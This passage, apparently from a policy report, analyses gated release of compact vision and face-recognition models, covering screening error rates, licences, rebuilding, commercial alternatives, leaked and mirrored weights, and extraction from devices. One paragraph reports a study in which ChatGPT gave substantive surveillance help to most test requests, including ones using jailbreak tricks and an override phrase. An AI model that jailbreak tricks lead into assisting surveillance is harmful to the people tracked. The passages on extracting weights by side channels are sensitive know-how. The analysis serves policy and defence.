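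Haas and colleagues don't say whether INTERPOL received the weights or sent pictures for the researchers to analyse. Sending pictures would be a small, manual form of remote access, practical only while requests were few.

### Researchers who saw the risk and published

Most compact models have no gate, even when their developers foresee surveillance. Saha and colleagues, who made face detection possible on a microcontroller in 2020, warned that their method could enable "cheap, low-latency and low-power tracking systems" and the abuse of wearable devices. They also expected the method to help people with impaired vision and to protect privacy by keeping pictures on the device. They concluded that the outcome "depends on the user" and published their code.

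Developers influence who uses their technology, so the fact that the outcome depends on the user doesn't alone justify open release. A better defence in this case was that the technology had limited use for tracking. On the chip the researchers tested, one version of their face detector took 10.45 seconds to process a picture, in which time a pedestrian would walk about 15 metres. The risk was greater with later hardware, which could run the same method faster.

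Wilson's May 2026 paper on TinySSL, the 378 KB image model described earlier, is more specific. Wilson names surveillance sensors and covert monitoring devices as the most plausible misuse, and notes that low power consumption makes long operation practical. Wilson suggests auditing devices, documenting the model's intended use and training only on licensed academic pictures, but none of these measures would stop someone from hiding a sensor.

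Wilson nevertheless decided that the model needed no gate when answering the checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The eleventh question is whether a paper describes "safeguards that have been put in place for responsible release" of data or models with "a high risk for misuse". Its examples are language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Wilson answered that the question didn't apply because the model was a 378 KB image-recognition network that doesn't generate anything and was trained on public academic datasets.

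The conclusion is reasonable, because TinySSL recognises objects poorly and Wilson didn't train it to tell people apart. But small size is a poor reason to consider a model harmless, since one face detector by Saha and colleagues is 160 KB, less than half the size of TinySSL. Whether a model generates pictures also matters little for surveillance, which depends on models that recognise things.

The checklist leaves authors to judge their own risk. Its guidance for high-risk models suggests usage rules, restrictions on access or safety filters, but accepts a good-faith effort and adds that many papers don't need safeguards. The guidance for the preceding question, on broader impacts, lists surveillance among possible harms and gated release among possible remedies. An author who reads only the examples in question 11 could easily conclude that the question doesn't apply to a small recognition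 model. The paper on RPFQ-ViT gave the same answer for image classifiers. These two papers show that authors can answer the question in a sentence or two, though they don't show how authors generally answer it.

### Screening as a classification problem

Screening can let in applicants who intend to misuse a model and turn away those who don't. Suppose 200 people apply and 10 of them intend to misuse the model. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of these abusers and wrongly refuse 10 per cent of the other 190 applicants, they stop six abusers and let in four. They also turn away 19 legitimate users, about three for every abuser they stop.

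With n applicants, of whom a fraction p are abusers, a catch rate c and a wrongful refusal rate r, the results are:

abusers admitted = n × p × (1 − c)

legitimate users refused = n × (1 − p) × r

The table compares this review with a form that accepts everyone and with a stricter review. The rates are illustrative.

| Gate | Abusers caught | Legitimate users refused | Abusers admitted | Legitimate users admitted |
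|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through form | 0% | 0% | 10 | 190 |
| Review in the example | 60% | 10% | 4 | 171 |
| Stricter review | 90% | 40% | 1 | 114 |

As with false alerts in a crowd, the results depend on how rare the target is. If only two of the 200 applicants intended misuse, reviewers with the same 60 and 10 per cent rates would turn away about 16 legitimate users for every abuser they stopped. Each refusal would still look reasonable to the reviewer, because nobody finds out what a refused applicant would have done.

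How much it matters that four abusers out of ten get through depends on the harm. If each abuser would stalk one person, stopping six could protect six people, provided the abusers can't find a substitute. But if a single abuser could put the weights online for everyone, the gate has to stop all ten. With a 60 per cent catch rate and independent decisions, the chance of that is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Even the stricter review would stop all ten only about 35 per cent of the time.

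Abusers can also try again. Hugging Face stops a rejected user from reapplying, but the same person could open an account under another name. If reviewers have a 60 per cent chance of catching each attempt, someone who applies three times has a 78 per cent chance of getting in. The chance may be higher, because applicants learn something from each refusal about what reviewers look for.

A gate may stop more abusers than these figures suggest by discouraging some from applying. A stalker who would download a file anonymously may not want to give strangers a name and address. The figures leave these people out because the developer never sees them. They also leave out legitimate users who give up because the form requires too much or the answer takes too long.

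### Why reviewers can't check intent

Reviewers can check an applicant's e-mail address, employer and publications, but the decision depends on how the applicant will use the files, which these records don't show. A doctoral student with an excellent record may later take the files to a job at a surveillance company, or a project to count passengers may start following them.

Most developers have few means of investigating applicants. Applications for UniHCP go to a single e-mail address on the first author's own web domain. A busy researcher can search for an applicant's name and read a few papers, but can't inspect a laboratory or interview colleagues. The researcher may also have moved to another field by the time a recipient breaks the agreement.

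Police and security agencies are a particular problem for gated release because they can apply honestly. They have official addresses, legal powers and purposes that most people support. A police force may sincerely request a re-identification model to look for missing children, and may later use it to follow protesters. Its officers may regard both as ordinary police work, in which case they have no reason to hide either use behind a false name or an invented project.

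The meaning of a catch rate therefore depends on whom the developer counts as an abuser. If the developer counts a police force that plans to scan every face in a city centre as a legitimate user, it won't record admitting that force as an error. It could then reject every stalker and still supply the organisations best able to carry out mass surveillance. But refusing all police forces would also deny access to investigators looking for a kidnapped child.

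A developer could refuse applicants from countries whose governments have poor human-rights records. This would be easier than judging each applicant's intent, but it would also exclude students and engineers from those countries, and a government agency could still apply through a university or private supplier. Such a rule might produce refusals like those reported for SAM 3.1, though Meta may not have one.

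### What a licence can enforce

Once an applicant has the files, the developer relies mainly on the research-only agreement. The agreement is a contract, so a developer who discovers a breach can demand that the recipient stop using the model and delete it, and sue if they refuse. This threat works best on companies with a reputation and money to lose, because their customers and investors may ask whether they have the right to use the software.

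Gated release works much less well when the developer can't discover a breach of its terms. An on-device model sends no data back to its developer. Someone who takes apart a suspicious camera might compare its model's weights with the originals, but quantisation and further training change the weights. A hidden camera may never be noticed. Even if the developer finds a breach by a foreign police force, a court in the developer's own country may have no power to stop it.

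The wording of the terms also affects whom they restrict. "Research" can include research on better surveillance, so a university laboratory that improves person tracking for the police could comply with a research-only agreement. A ban on unlawful purposes doesn't cover surveillance that the law allows or requires. A ban on commercial use stops a start-up from selling glasses to blind people, but it may not apply to a police force, because the police aren't selling a product. Zhou's medical model has a standard Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use but allows anyone with a copy to share it non-commercially, so the licence does little to control who has the model.

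Some licences list forbidden uses instead of permitted users. Several developers of image generators have adopted Responsible AI Licences, which work this way and require anyone who passes the model on to include the same restrictions. A vision developer could use one to forbid identifying people without their consent, while allowing companies to build other products. This targets surveillance more directly than a ban on commercial use and allows far more legitimate users. But it still depends on contract law and on someone discovering a breach.

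Someone who gets the weights from a recipient usually hasn't signed a contract with the developer. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so the developer may have a claim against the recipient but not against the person now running the model. Copyright might help, but in many countries it's unclear whether it protects weights, because they are calculated by a training program rather than written by a person.

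## Rebuilding or replacing a withheld model

An applicant whom a developer refuses can still get a similar capability by rewriting the code from the published paper, training new weights, adapting an open model, or buying a finished product. The first three require few resources for a compact model, because it takes little computing power to train. In past cases, a replacement usually appeared within months, but matching the original sometimes took years.

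### Rewriting the code

To rewrite a model's code, an engineer needs to know how its layers fit together, what error the training minimises, and settings such as how far each training step changes the weights. Research papers give most of this because reviewers need it to judge the work. For example, in March 2015 three Google researchers described how they had trained FaceNet, a face-recognition model, but the company did not release the code, the weights or the training photographs.

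FaceNet's training works on three pictures at a time: an anchor, a second picture of the same person, and a picture of someone else. If the model gives them the embeddings a, p and n, the error is:

L = max(0, |a − p|² − |a − n|² + m)

The error falls to zero once the stranger's embedding is farther from the anchor than the matching embedding is, by at least the margin m. An engineer can program this formula in a few lines, and free software exists for loading pictures, finding faces and adjusting weights. Details the paper omits are harder to recover. Without a step in cleaning the data, or a setting that took the original team weeks to find, the copy can score well below the published result with no sign of what went wrong.

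AI agents can now do some of the work of rebuilding a withheld model. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 machine learning papers without the original code. The best agent scored 21 per cent. On a few of the papers, researchers with doctoral training scored 41 per cent after 48 hours of work.

Those scores date from April 2025 and are weak evidence about current models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported on 20 November 2026 that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On its mostly software tasks, the length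 doubles about every 3.6 months.

Suppose a skilled engineer would need three working days, or 24 hours, to rewrite the training code for a compact model. By METR's measure, an agent should succeed in roughly half its attempts. The user can run several attempts and check each result against the test score reported in the paper. Three independent attempts would give an 87.5 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.5³). The true chance is lower if the paper omits something that every attempt needs.

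Withholding code alone therefore causes a delay of a few days for anyone who has the paper and can use such an agent. The delay is longer if the code contains tricks that the paper doesn't mention. PIGEON's developers made the better choice by publishing their code and withholding the weights.

AI companies could train their models to refuse such work, but refusals are unreliable. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) submitted 110 surveillance requests through ChatGPT's free public website, half in plain language and half using tricks meant to get round its safeguards. They ran each request once in a fresh session and read every reply to judge whether it gave substantive help. ChatGPT helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 that used tricks, or 66 per cent overall. When they added a standard phrase to the start of the 22 plain requests that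 had failed, eight succeeded.

Hussain and Vincent chose the requests to cover seven kinds of task and adjusted them after pilot runs on ChatGPT. They say the set isn't a representative sample, so the 66 per cent figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT helps real users with surveillance. The scoring is fairly robust, since two AI judges agreed with the human labels in 84.5 to 95.5 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and its instructions. But the scoring only measures whether a reply contained substantive help, not whether someone could build a working system from it.

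Better refusals by language models would do little to stop someone from rebuilding a withheld vision model. The user can ask for help reproducing a published paper, which is a normal research task, and never mention surveillance. A user who is refused can switch to a language model with downloadable weights.

### Training new weights

Training new weights requires labelled pictures, a graphics processor and a way to test the result. The table estimates the cost of training a compact face-recognition model from scratch. It uses the same number of pictures as Setyawan and colleagues used for FaceLiVTv2, and the other inputs are assumptions.

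| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures processed | 17 million faces, each used 20 times | 340 million |
| Multiplications per picture | 300 million in the model, plus 184 million in a temporary layer that compares the picture with all 360,232 people in the collection | 484 million |
| Operations per picture | Two per multiplication, tripled because training also has to work out how to adjust the weights | 2.9 billion |
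| Time for one run | One processor doing 10 trillion useful operations a second | 27 hours |
| Rent for one run | $2 an hour | $55 |
| Rent for ten runs | Nine trial runs and a final one | $550 |
| Labour | 80 hours at $100 an hour | $8,000 |
| **Total** | | **about $8,500** |

The assumed speed is conservative, since a modern data-centre processor can do well over 100 trillion operations a second when fully used. Small models rarely use it fully, because it spends much of its time waiting for images. The rental price has little effect on the total, which would be about $10,700 even at $10 an hour. Labour is more than 90 per cent of the cost, and coding agents are reducing that part.

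Older projects give a rough check. *OpenFace 0.2.0* (2016), a post about an open face-recognition library based on FaceNet, reports that training on about 500,000 pictures took one day. It mentions a single Tesla K40, a processor far slower than today's.

A large model for analyzing images of people costs more to rebuild. Training UniHCP, the gated model described earlier, took 10,560 processor-hours. At $2 per processor-hour, repeating the run would cost about $21,000, roughly the price of two of Hong Kong's new cameras. A well-funded applicant whom the developers refused could collect the datasets and train the model with the public script.

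Data is the most likely obstacle. Owners of face and person datasets can require an application, forbid commercial use, or withdraw the files, and privacy law can make it illegal to collect new data. These limits hinder an abusive small firm, which has to rely on whatever public collections remain, much more than an abusive government with passport photographs or a social network with its users' pictures.

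Police-level accuracy is also difficult to test. London's police operate at a false match rate of about one in 5 billion, so a developer needs about 5 billion comparisons between different people to expect even one false match. Photographs of 100,000 people provide that many pairs, but if a few people appear twice under different names, those labelling errors will outnumber the model's false matches. So $8,500 could pay for a model that recognises regular visitors to a shop, but not for one that can search a city's crowds with few false alerts.

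### Adapting an open model

Starting from published weights is usually cheaper. Market-1501, the standard re-identification test, has 12,936 training pictures of 751 people. Fine-tuning a small open encoder on them, using each picture 60 times at 1,000 pictures a second, takes 13 minutes and costs less than 50 cents at the same rental price. Most of the work is preparing the data and checking the result.

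The main problem is that a re-identification model trained on one set of cameras tends to do much worse on another, where the lighting, camera angles and clothing are different. An operator can fix this by labelling footage from the cameras they plan to use. A city with its own network can do that, while a stalker with one hidden camera and one target may not need to.

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. If a developer withholds a model completely, outsiders can't collect its outputs and have to use a different teacher, which may be weaker at the task. If the developer offers remote access, outsiders can send in pictures and train a student on the answers. If the developer limits requests to one picture a second, collecting answers for 17 million pictures would take 197 days. The developer can also watch for customers who send millions of unrelated faces.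 But a student that only has to learn one narrow task may need far fewer pictures.

### Buying a product

Buying face recognition requires no engineers. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who has written a book on the industry, told The Jordan Harbinger Show that hundreds of companies sell it, some of them to anyone. In a talk at the University of Virginia's law school, Hill described PimEyes, a website that finds other pictures of a face online. A subscription costs about $30 a month and allows 25 searches a day. Customers are supposed to search only for themselves, but nothing technical stops them from searching for others. One user told Hill that he had used it to find the real names of women in pornography, and then to look for naked pictures of his female Facebook friends.

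Restricting access to a research model hardly matters if an abuser only wants to find pictures of someone online. PimEyes, a face search engine, supplies the model, the database and the computer for the price of a few cinema tickets, and the user needs only a photograph. It can't replace a withheld model for every use, because it searches the web and doesn't follow people through a camera network.

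Sellers can refuse customers, and courts can restrict sales. Clearview AI, an American company with a database of billions of photographs from the web, settled a lawsuit by agreeing not to sell that database to private companies or individuals. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia found its practices illegal, and it stopped doing business in Europe. Clearview also has a version without the database, which customers can run on their own pictures, according to *Your Face Belongs to Us*, an interview with Hill (Hendrix, 2023). A government that already has photographs of its citizens would lose little by buying that version.

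Competitors can also supply what one seller refuses to. Flock Safety, the number-plate camera company, says it will not add face recognition to its devices. *Surveillance Company Tells Cops It Wants to Add Facial Recognition* (Koebler, 2026) reported on 29 September 2026 that VIDIZMO, a video-analysis company, was advertising face recognition for Flock footage. In May, a VIDIZMO salesperson had emailed a deputy police chief in Johnson City, Tennessee, offering to make Flock data and body-camera video searchable by face. The email quoted a price "from just $127 per user per month", according to Bot Mutiny's *VIDIZMO Pitches Facial Recognition on Flock Camera Data* (2026). At that price, one user would cost $1,524 a year, less than a fifth of the estimated cost of training a model.

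Despite the sales pitch, VIDIZMO's chief executive, Nadeem Khan, told Koebler that the company hadn't yet run face recognition on Flock footage or built the tool to export it. Johnson City's police said they never took a call. Flock's refusal may therefore still be effective in practice. But Khan said police can import clips they have exported themselves, which could get around the refusal without Flock's involvement. The results might still be poor, since cameras aimed at number plates may capture few usable faces.

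Koebler's newsletter *Surveillance Finds a Way* (2026) argued that surveillance companies can't be left to regulate themselves, because "one company's red line is another company's business opportunity". This had already happened with body cameras. Axon, the largest American supplier, announced in 2019 that it would not put face recognition in its cameras. A smaller rival, Wolfcom, was soon pitching cameras with live face recognition to police across the country, according to Techdirt's *Wolfcom Decides It Wants To Be The First US Body Cam Company*. Wolfcom claimed at least 1,500 police departments, universities and federal bodies as customers for its existing cameras.

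Companies that refuse to offer face recognition can also reverse that decision. In December 2025, after refusing for about six years, Axon began testing it on body cameras with police in Edmonton, Canada. Ring, the doorbell-camera company, had also said it would not offer face recognition, but that same month it introduced a feature that recognises familiar faces. During Axon's refusal, police who wanted face recognition on body cameras had to buy from a less established company or do without, so the refusal probably did reduce its use.

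Companies that can build their own models also buy them. Meta licensed software for up to 10 million face templates from Rank One Computing, a Denver company that gets about 80 per cent of its revenue from governments. The US Marshals Service uses Rank One's software to confirm prisoners' identities. Meta's licence was for a test version of the app that runs its glasses, and WIRED found that it was still active in June 2026. The public version of the app contained unused code for loading Rank One's software, alongside Meta's own system. Biometric Update, a trade publication, notes that the licence also covered liveness detection, which checks that a camera is seeing a real person and not a photograph.

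Meta wouldn't say when or why it bought the licence, so it's unclear whether it used Rank One's software while building its own or as a comparison. If every university had withheld its face-recognition models, Meta would still have had its own system and Rank One's.

### FaceNet and OpenFace

OpenFace, the first open replacement for FaceNet, took about six months to appear. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open software, dates its public code page to 16 September 2015. Amos, Ludwiczuk and Satyanarayanan developed it at Carnegie Mellon University, based on Google's FaceNet paper. TNW (2015) recommended it to readers that October, quoting the developers' statement that it beat every other open face-recognition program they knew of.

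OpenFace was much less accurate than Google's FaceNet. On LFW, the test with 6,000 pairs of photographs, Google had reported 99.63 per cent for FaceNet. OpenFace's first version scored 76.1 per cent, and guessing would score 50. In January 2016 the developers raised OpenFace's score to 92.9 per cent, which still meant about 19 times as many errors as FaceNet. If each model's errors were split evenly between false matches and misses, a stranger would falsely match about 35 people on a list of 500 with OpenFace, compared with about two with FaceNet.

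Publishing the code brought in Bartosz Ludwiczuk, a member of the project's mailing list, who made it much better within four months. For each triplet, the original code ran three copies of the network, even though many triplets shared the same pictures. With 20 pictures each of 15 people, there are 2,850 pairs of the same person to build triplets from, but only 300 different pictures. The original code would have needed 29 passes through the network to cover all the pairs. Ludwiczuk realised that the program could process the 300 pictures once and then combine their embeddings into triplets. This cut the training time from a week to a day.

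*OpenFace 0.2.0* attributes the remaining gap to data. The developers had 500,000 pictures of about 10,000 people, taken from the largest public collections of the time, while Google had hundreds of millions of pictures. They ended the announcement by asking anyone with a larger collection to contact them. Open models passed FaceNet's LFW score in early 2018, almost three years after the FaceNet paper, when the ArcFace project reported 99.83 per cent. By 2024 EdgeFace-XS, a model small enough to run on a phone, had also passed it.

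Google hadn't withheld FaceNet as a safeguard, and it published the method in detail. The delay would probably have been longer without that detail. OpenFace's page included a request not to use the software in ways that violate privacy, but the licence allowed almost any use. By April 2025, users of the code-sharing site GitHub had made about 3,600 copies of the project to work on.

### CLIP, YOLO and geolocation

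OpenAI released CLIP in stages. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, the method used to search camera footage by description. In January 2021 OpenAI published the paper and the weights of two smaller versions, and said that surveillance and face recognition were outside the model's intended uses. It released larger versions over the next 15 months, ending with the best one in April 2022. It never released the 400 million captioned pictures it had used for training.

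Volunteers first replaced the training data that OpenAI had withheld. In August 2021 LAION, a non-profit group, published a list of 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It discarded pictures that didn't fit their captions, using one of the small CLIP models that OpenAI had released. A project called OpenCLIP then trained a copy of that small model on the new collection. The copy sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with about 63 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the original.

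OpenCLIP beat OpenAI's best version of CLIP in September 2022, scoring 78.0 per cent against 76.2. This was 20 months after the CLIP paper and five months after OpenAI had released that version itself. Staged release therefore delayed access to the best version by 15 months, until OpenAI chose to release it. Training OpenCLIP's model took hundreds of processors, far more than a compact face model needs.

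YOLO is a family of fast object detectors that many developers use to find people in live video. In February 2020 its creator, Joseph Redmon, announced that he had given up computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy. In April three other researchers published YOLOv4, which scored 43.5 on the COCO benchmark, compared with 33.0 for Redmon's last version. The company Ultralytics released YOLOv5 in June.

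Redmon left the older code and weights online, and one of the three researchers, Alexey Bochkovskiy, had been maintaining his own version of the code for years. So YOLO shows that one person's departure didn't slow a busy field, but not how long the others would have needed without Redmon's files.

PIGEON's weights are still unavailable, but an open model with similar accuracy appeared less than three months after the paper. In September 2023 Vivanco Cepeda, Nayak and Shah published GeoCLIP with its code and weights. On a standard set of about 3,000 photographs, it placed 34.5 per cent within 25 km of the right location, compared with 36.7 per cent for the version of PIGEON that works on any photograph. GeoCLIP placed more photographs within 1 km, 14.1 per cent against 11.3, and that range matters more to a stalker. By April 2025 people were locating their holiday pictures with OpenAI's o3,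 a general-purpose model that they did not have to download or train.

| Withheld or stopped | Replacement | Delay | As good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, March 2015 | OpenFace, September 2015 | 6 months | No. Open models took almost three years to match it on LFW |
| CLIP's best version, January 2021 | OpenCLIP, September 2022 | 20 months | Better, but OpenAI had already released the original |
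| Redmon's work on YOLO, February 2020 | YOLOv4, April 2020 | 2 months | Better |
| PIGEON, July 2023 | GeoCLIP, September 2023 | Under 3 months | About equal on general photographs |

These delays may make replacement look easier than it usually is. All four models were famous, and famous models attract imitators. When a developer withholds an obscure model and nobody rebuilds it, the case goes unreported. The GeoCLIP and PIGEON teams were also working on a popular problem at the same time, so GeoCLIP was not a response to PIGEON. Such parallel work would not help someone who wants an unusual capability.

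### Face search before Clearview

The longest delay followed a decision to withhold a whole service. In 2011 Google's then chairman, Eric Schmidt, said face search was the one technology the company had built and decided to hold back, because of what a dictator might do with it. Facebook later built something similar and didn't release it either. In Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*, Hill describes a video of Facebook engineers with a smartphone fixed to the brim of a baseball cap. When the wearer looked at someone, the phone called out that person's name.

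Hill calls Clearview's advantage "ethical arbitrage", meaning that it profited from doing what more cautious companies considered wrong. Its main founder, Hoan Ton-That, had previously made Facebook quizzes and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people's photographs. *AI*, a November 2023 opinion piece by Sidley, dates the company to 2017. When Hill came across it in autumn 2019, it had 3 billion pictures of faces and was selling searches to police.

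Hill first assumed that Clearview had made a technical breakthrough, but later concluded that it hadn't. According to Sidley, Clearview's founders started with open-source software, and Hill told UVA Law that Ton-That's progress "speaks to the power of open-source technology". OpenFace was available at the time under a licence that would have allowed Clearview to use it, but neither account identifies the software Clearview used.

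Clearview also needed photographs. Ton-That told Hill that the payment app Venmo showed its users' public transactions on its website as they happened. He wrote a program that visited the site every few seconds and saved the profile pictures with links to the accounts, which gave him a million faces. Clearview then did the same across the web. Google and Facebook had withheld their face-search tools, but Facebook's pages were full of photographs of named people. Several companies sent letters telling Clearview to stop, but as of September 2023 Hill knew of none that had sued.

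About six years passed between Schmidt's statement and Clearview's founding. The companies' restraint doesn't explain all of that time, because outsiders had no good published method to copy until about 2014. But Google and Facebook had the photographs, the engineers and hundreds of millions of users. If either had launched face search in 2011, strangers could have identified one another years earlier. Hill told Hendrix that someone else would probably have built Clearview's product eventually, though the company's founders were unusually willing to break the taboo.

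### Where withholding has lasted

Some withheld models still have no proven open equivalent. NEC and IDEMIA don't publish the weights of their best face-recognition systems. The lowest false match rate in EdgeFace's published results is far too high for London's watchlist. Larger open models do better, but their developers rarely test them at the low rates such a watchlist requires. An organisation that can't buy from either company may therefore have to accept many more false alerts when it scans crowds against a long watchlist.

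Vendors that withhold their weights still supply police forces and border agencies, so secrecy doesn't keep the technology from the organisations most likely to use it on whole populations. But because the weights are withheld, a vendor that refuses to supply a particular government can deny it the most accurate models, at least until a competitor agrees to sell.

A university group that withholds a compact model is less able to delay others, because it usually isn't far ahead of them. Withholding a model causes the longest delay when the developer has a large lead, hasn't fully described the method, and trained on pictures that others can't collect. Google trained FaceNet on photographs that others couldn't collect, and outsiders took years to match the model even though Google had published a paper on it.

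## Leaked, mirrored and extracted copies

A developer can shut down a service on its own server, but can't recall a copy of the weights or see how a recipient uses it offline. The copy can also reach people the developer never screened.

### The chance of a leak

The example review described earlier admitted 175 of 200 applicants. Suppose each of the 175 has a 0.5 per cent chance of passing the weights to an outsider, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is 0.995¹⁷⁵, or about 42 per cent, so the chance of at least one leak is about 58 per cent. With n recipients who each leak with probability q, the formula is:

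P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Recipients | 0.1% chance each | 0.5% chance each | 2% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 175 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | almost 100% |

The 0.5 per cent chance of each recipient leaking is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With 175 recipients, the overall risk stays below 5 per cent only if each recipient's chance of leaking is below about 1 in 3,400. If the 0.5 per cent is an annual chance, the chance of at least one leak within five years is almost 99 per cent.

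The calculation also treats all recipients alike, although four of the 175 were abusers the reviewers had missed. If each of those four has a 20 per cent chance of sharing the file, the chance of a leak rises to 83 per cent. The stricter review admitted one abuser and 114 legitimate users, which gives a 55 per cent chance on the same assumptions. Most of that risk comes from the legitimate users, because there are many of them and anyone can be careless with a file. The risk is lower if several recipients work in one laboratory and share a single copy.

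Public leaks do more harm than private ones. A student who shares the weights with a friend adds one user, but once the weights are posted publicly, anyone can get them without approval. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and copies spread across the web despite Meta's requests to remove them.

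### Open mirrors of gated models

Recipients can sometimes republish a gated model without breaking any rule. Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025) lets anyone who has the weights redistribute them under the same terms. Those terms forbid military use and espionage, require compliance with privacy law, and require users to delete the weights if Meta ends the agreement. They don't require redistributors to identify who downloads the files.

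Open copies of DINOv3 soon appeared. timm, a popular library of vision models, added DINOv3 on 17 September 2025, five weeks after the date of the licence, according to its *Changelog*. Its page for a small version, *vit_small_patch16_dinov3.lvd1689m*, lists an 86.4 MB weights file and shows no access form. The uploader works for Hugging Face, which also hosts Meta's gated version. Another Hugging Face user has duplicated a third user's copy, with Meta's licence attached. A different hosting platform has a copy of the repository for a larger version, including its *Model Card for DINOv3*.

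SAM 3, Meta's gated model for outlining objects, has at least three open mirrors. Cubert, a German camera company, published an exact copy, *SAM 3 (Segment Anything with Concepts) checkpoint (mirror)* (2026), on 4 September 2026. Cubert's software downloads the weights once and then runs offline, and the mirror lets its customers get them without opening a Hugging Face account. SceneWorks offers another exact copy, *sam3-mlx*, "only so the app can fetch the weights" without Meta's access procedure. The app uses SAM 3 to follow a person through a video. Æmotion Studio calls the third, *SAM3*, an "ungated mirror".

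All three publishers include Meta's licence and seem to have wanted to make things convenient for their users. But the mirrors let people get the weights without Meta's approval. In *Request for Reconsideration of Access to facebook/sam3*, a user appeals against Meta's refusal to provide the weights. That user can now download the same weights from Cubert without applying.

These mirrors provide less evidence about gates whose terms forbid redistribution, such as the agreement for the Instruct-ReID benchmark. Under such terms, a developer who finds a mirror can ask the hosting site to remove it. Exact copies are fairly easy to find, because a program can compute a hash, a short code that depends on every byte of the file, and look for matches. But a small change to the file produces a different hash, so this search misses the altered copy. For example, Æmotion Studio converted SAM 3 to another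 file format, which changes the hash without changing what the model does.

A model can also reappear after a site removes it. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, deleted thousands of models that imitate real people. As 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports, volunteers reuploaded them to Hugging Face, where a search for a celebrity's name doesn't find them. A separate website directs users to the new copy if they enter the old model's name, link or hash.

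A model's licence doesn't always stay with it. *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, a 2025 audit, compared the licences of 1.6 million models with those of 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 per cent of cases where developers put a model into an application, they dropped restrictive clauses and used a more permissive licence. Someone who gets the weights from such a project may never learn that the original developer prohibited a particular use.

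### Models inside products

A company that sells an on-device product gives every buyer a copy of the weights. It could refuse every outside request for its model and still ship 100,000 copies in cameras. If one buyer in 10,000 had the skill and desire to extract and publish the weights, the company could expect ten leaks, and a single leak would be enough to make the model public. An academic developer who licenses a gated model to a manufacturer faces the same risk, even if the manufacturer is honest.

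NeuralHash, the network behind Apple's abandoned photo-scanning plan, was an early example of an extracted model. A developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found it in software that Apple had been shipping since December 2020, and published instructions for running it outside Apple's devices on 18 August 2021, less than two weeks after Apple announced the plan. Within hours another researcher made two different pictures that produced the same hash. Apple replied that this was not the final version, and that a second check on its servers would catch such false matches. The extraction helped critics test Apple's claims. Outsiders could similarly run the face models that Meta later put in its glasses app.

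*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of these, 602 apps, or 41 per cent, stored at least some models without encryption or other protection, so anyone who downloaded the app could copy them. Only 26 per cent of the Google Play apps with such models encrypted them, compared with 66 per cent of those from one of the Chinese stores.

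Sun and colleagues then tried to extract encrypted models using simple, widely available tools. They picked 82 apps but could get the model to run in only 29, partly because many of the Chinese apps required a local phone number or bank account. They extracted models from 18 of the 29, or 62 per cent (the paper gives 66). Because developers often buy the same model from the same supplier, 347 apps relied on the extracted models and the protections that had failed. One 60 KB face detector was in 77 apps.

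These figures describe apps from about 2020, and protection may have improved since. They may also understate the problem at the time, since the researchers avoided sophisticated methods. There was a strong incentive to copy, as one Chinese supplier charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its face software offline on any number of devices. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies' apps contained the same licence, including one that 12 companies used. Some of this sharing may have been legitimate, but the supplier cannot count the devices using an offline licence.

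### Encryption and secure hardware

Encrypted weights can be read only with the right key, so encryption stops someone who has the app or the camera's memory card but not the key. To run the model, however, the device has to decrypt the weights, and an ordinary phone then keeps them in memory that its owner can inspect. Sun and colleagues exploited this weakness. One app had encrypted each of its models separately, packed them together and encrypted the package again, but the readable weights still ended up in memory.

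Secure hardware is meant to close this gap. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose memory other software can't read. If the device decrypts and runs the model entirely inside it, even someone who controls the phone's operating system can't simply copy the weights. In 2020, however, software in the protected area couldn't easily use the phone's graphics processor, which 54 per cent of the apps with on-device models used for speed. A camera maker that designs the whole device can choose a chip that decrypts the weights internally.

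Even then, someone who has the camera can measure the chip's power use or the radio signals it gives off. These vary slightly with the numbers in the calculation, so many measurements can reveal the weights. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) review studies in which researchers recovered weights from microcontrollers, Nvidia's Jetson computers and even an AMD design that encrypts them. Such attacks require physical access, equipment and expertise, so a rival company is more likely to use them than a stalker is.

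Kurian and colleagues also developed a defence for Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running models on devices. They train several versions of each layer that do the same job with different weights, and the device picks one at random each time it processes a picture. Three versions of each of ten layers give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations. To test the defence, they compare signals recorded while the chip processes one fixed picture with signals recorded while it processes random ones:

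t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two average signals, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, and N₁ and N₂ the numbers of measurements. A t above 4.5 or below −4.5 means the chip is leaking information. Switching between versions increases the variances, which moves t closer to zero. In its strongest setting, the defence brought t within these limits for most of a network and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

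The formula also shows that this defence slows an attack without making it impossible, because t doubles when an attacker takes four times as many measurements. The chip must also compute every version of a convolutional layer and discard all but one result, so three versions take about three times as much work, which is a lot for a battery-powered camera.

Protecting the weights does not stop a device's owner from abusing it. If a face-recognition camera lets its owner add names to a watchlist, a stalker can use it without ever extracting the model. Someone who can run the device freely can also feed it pictures and train a student model on its outputs.

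### Watermarking

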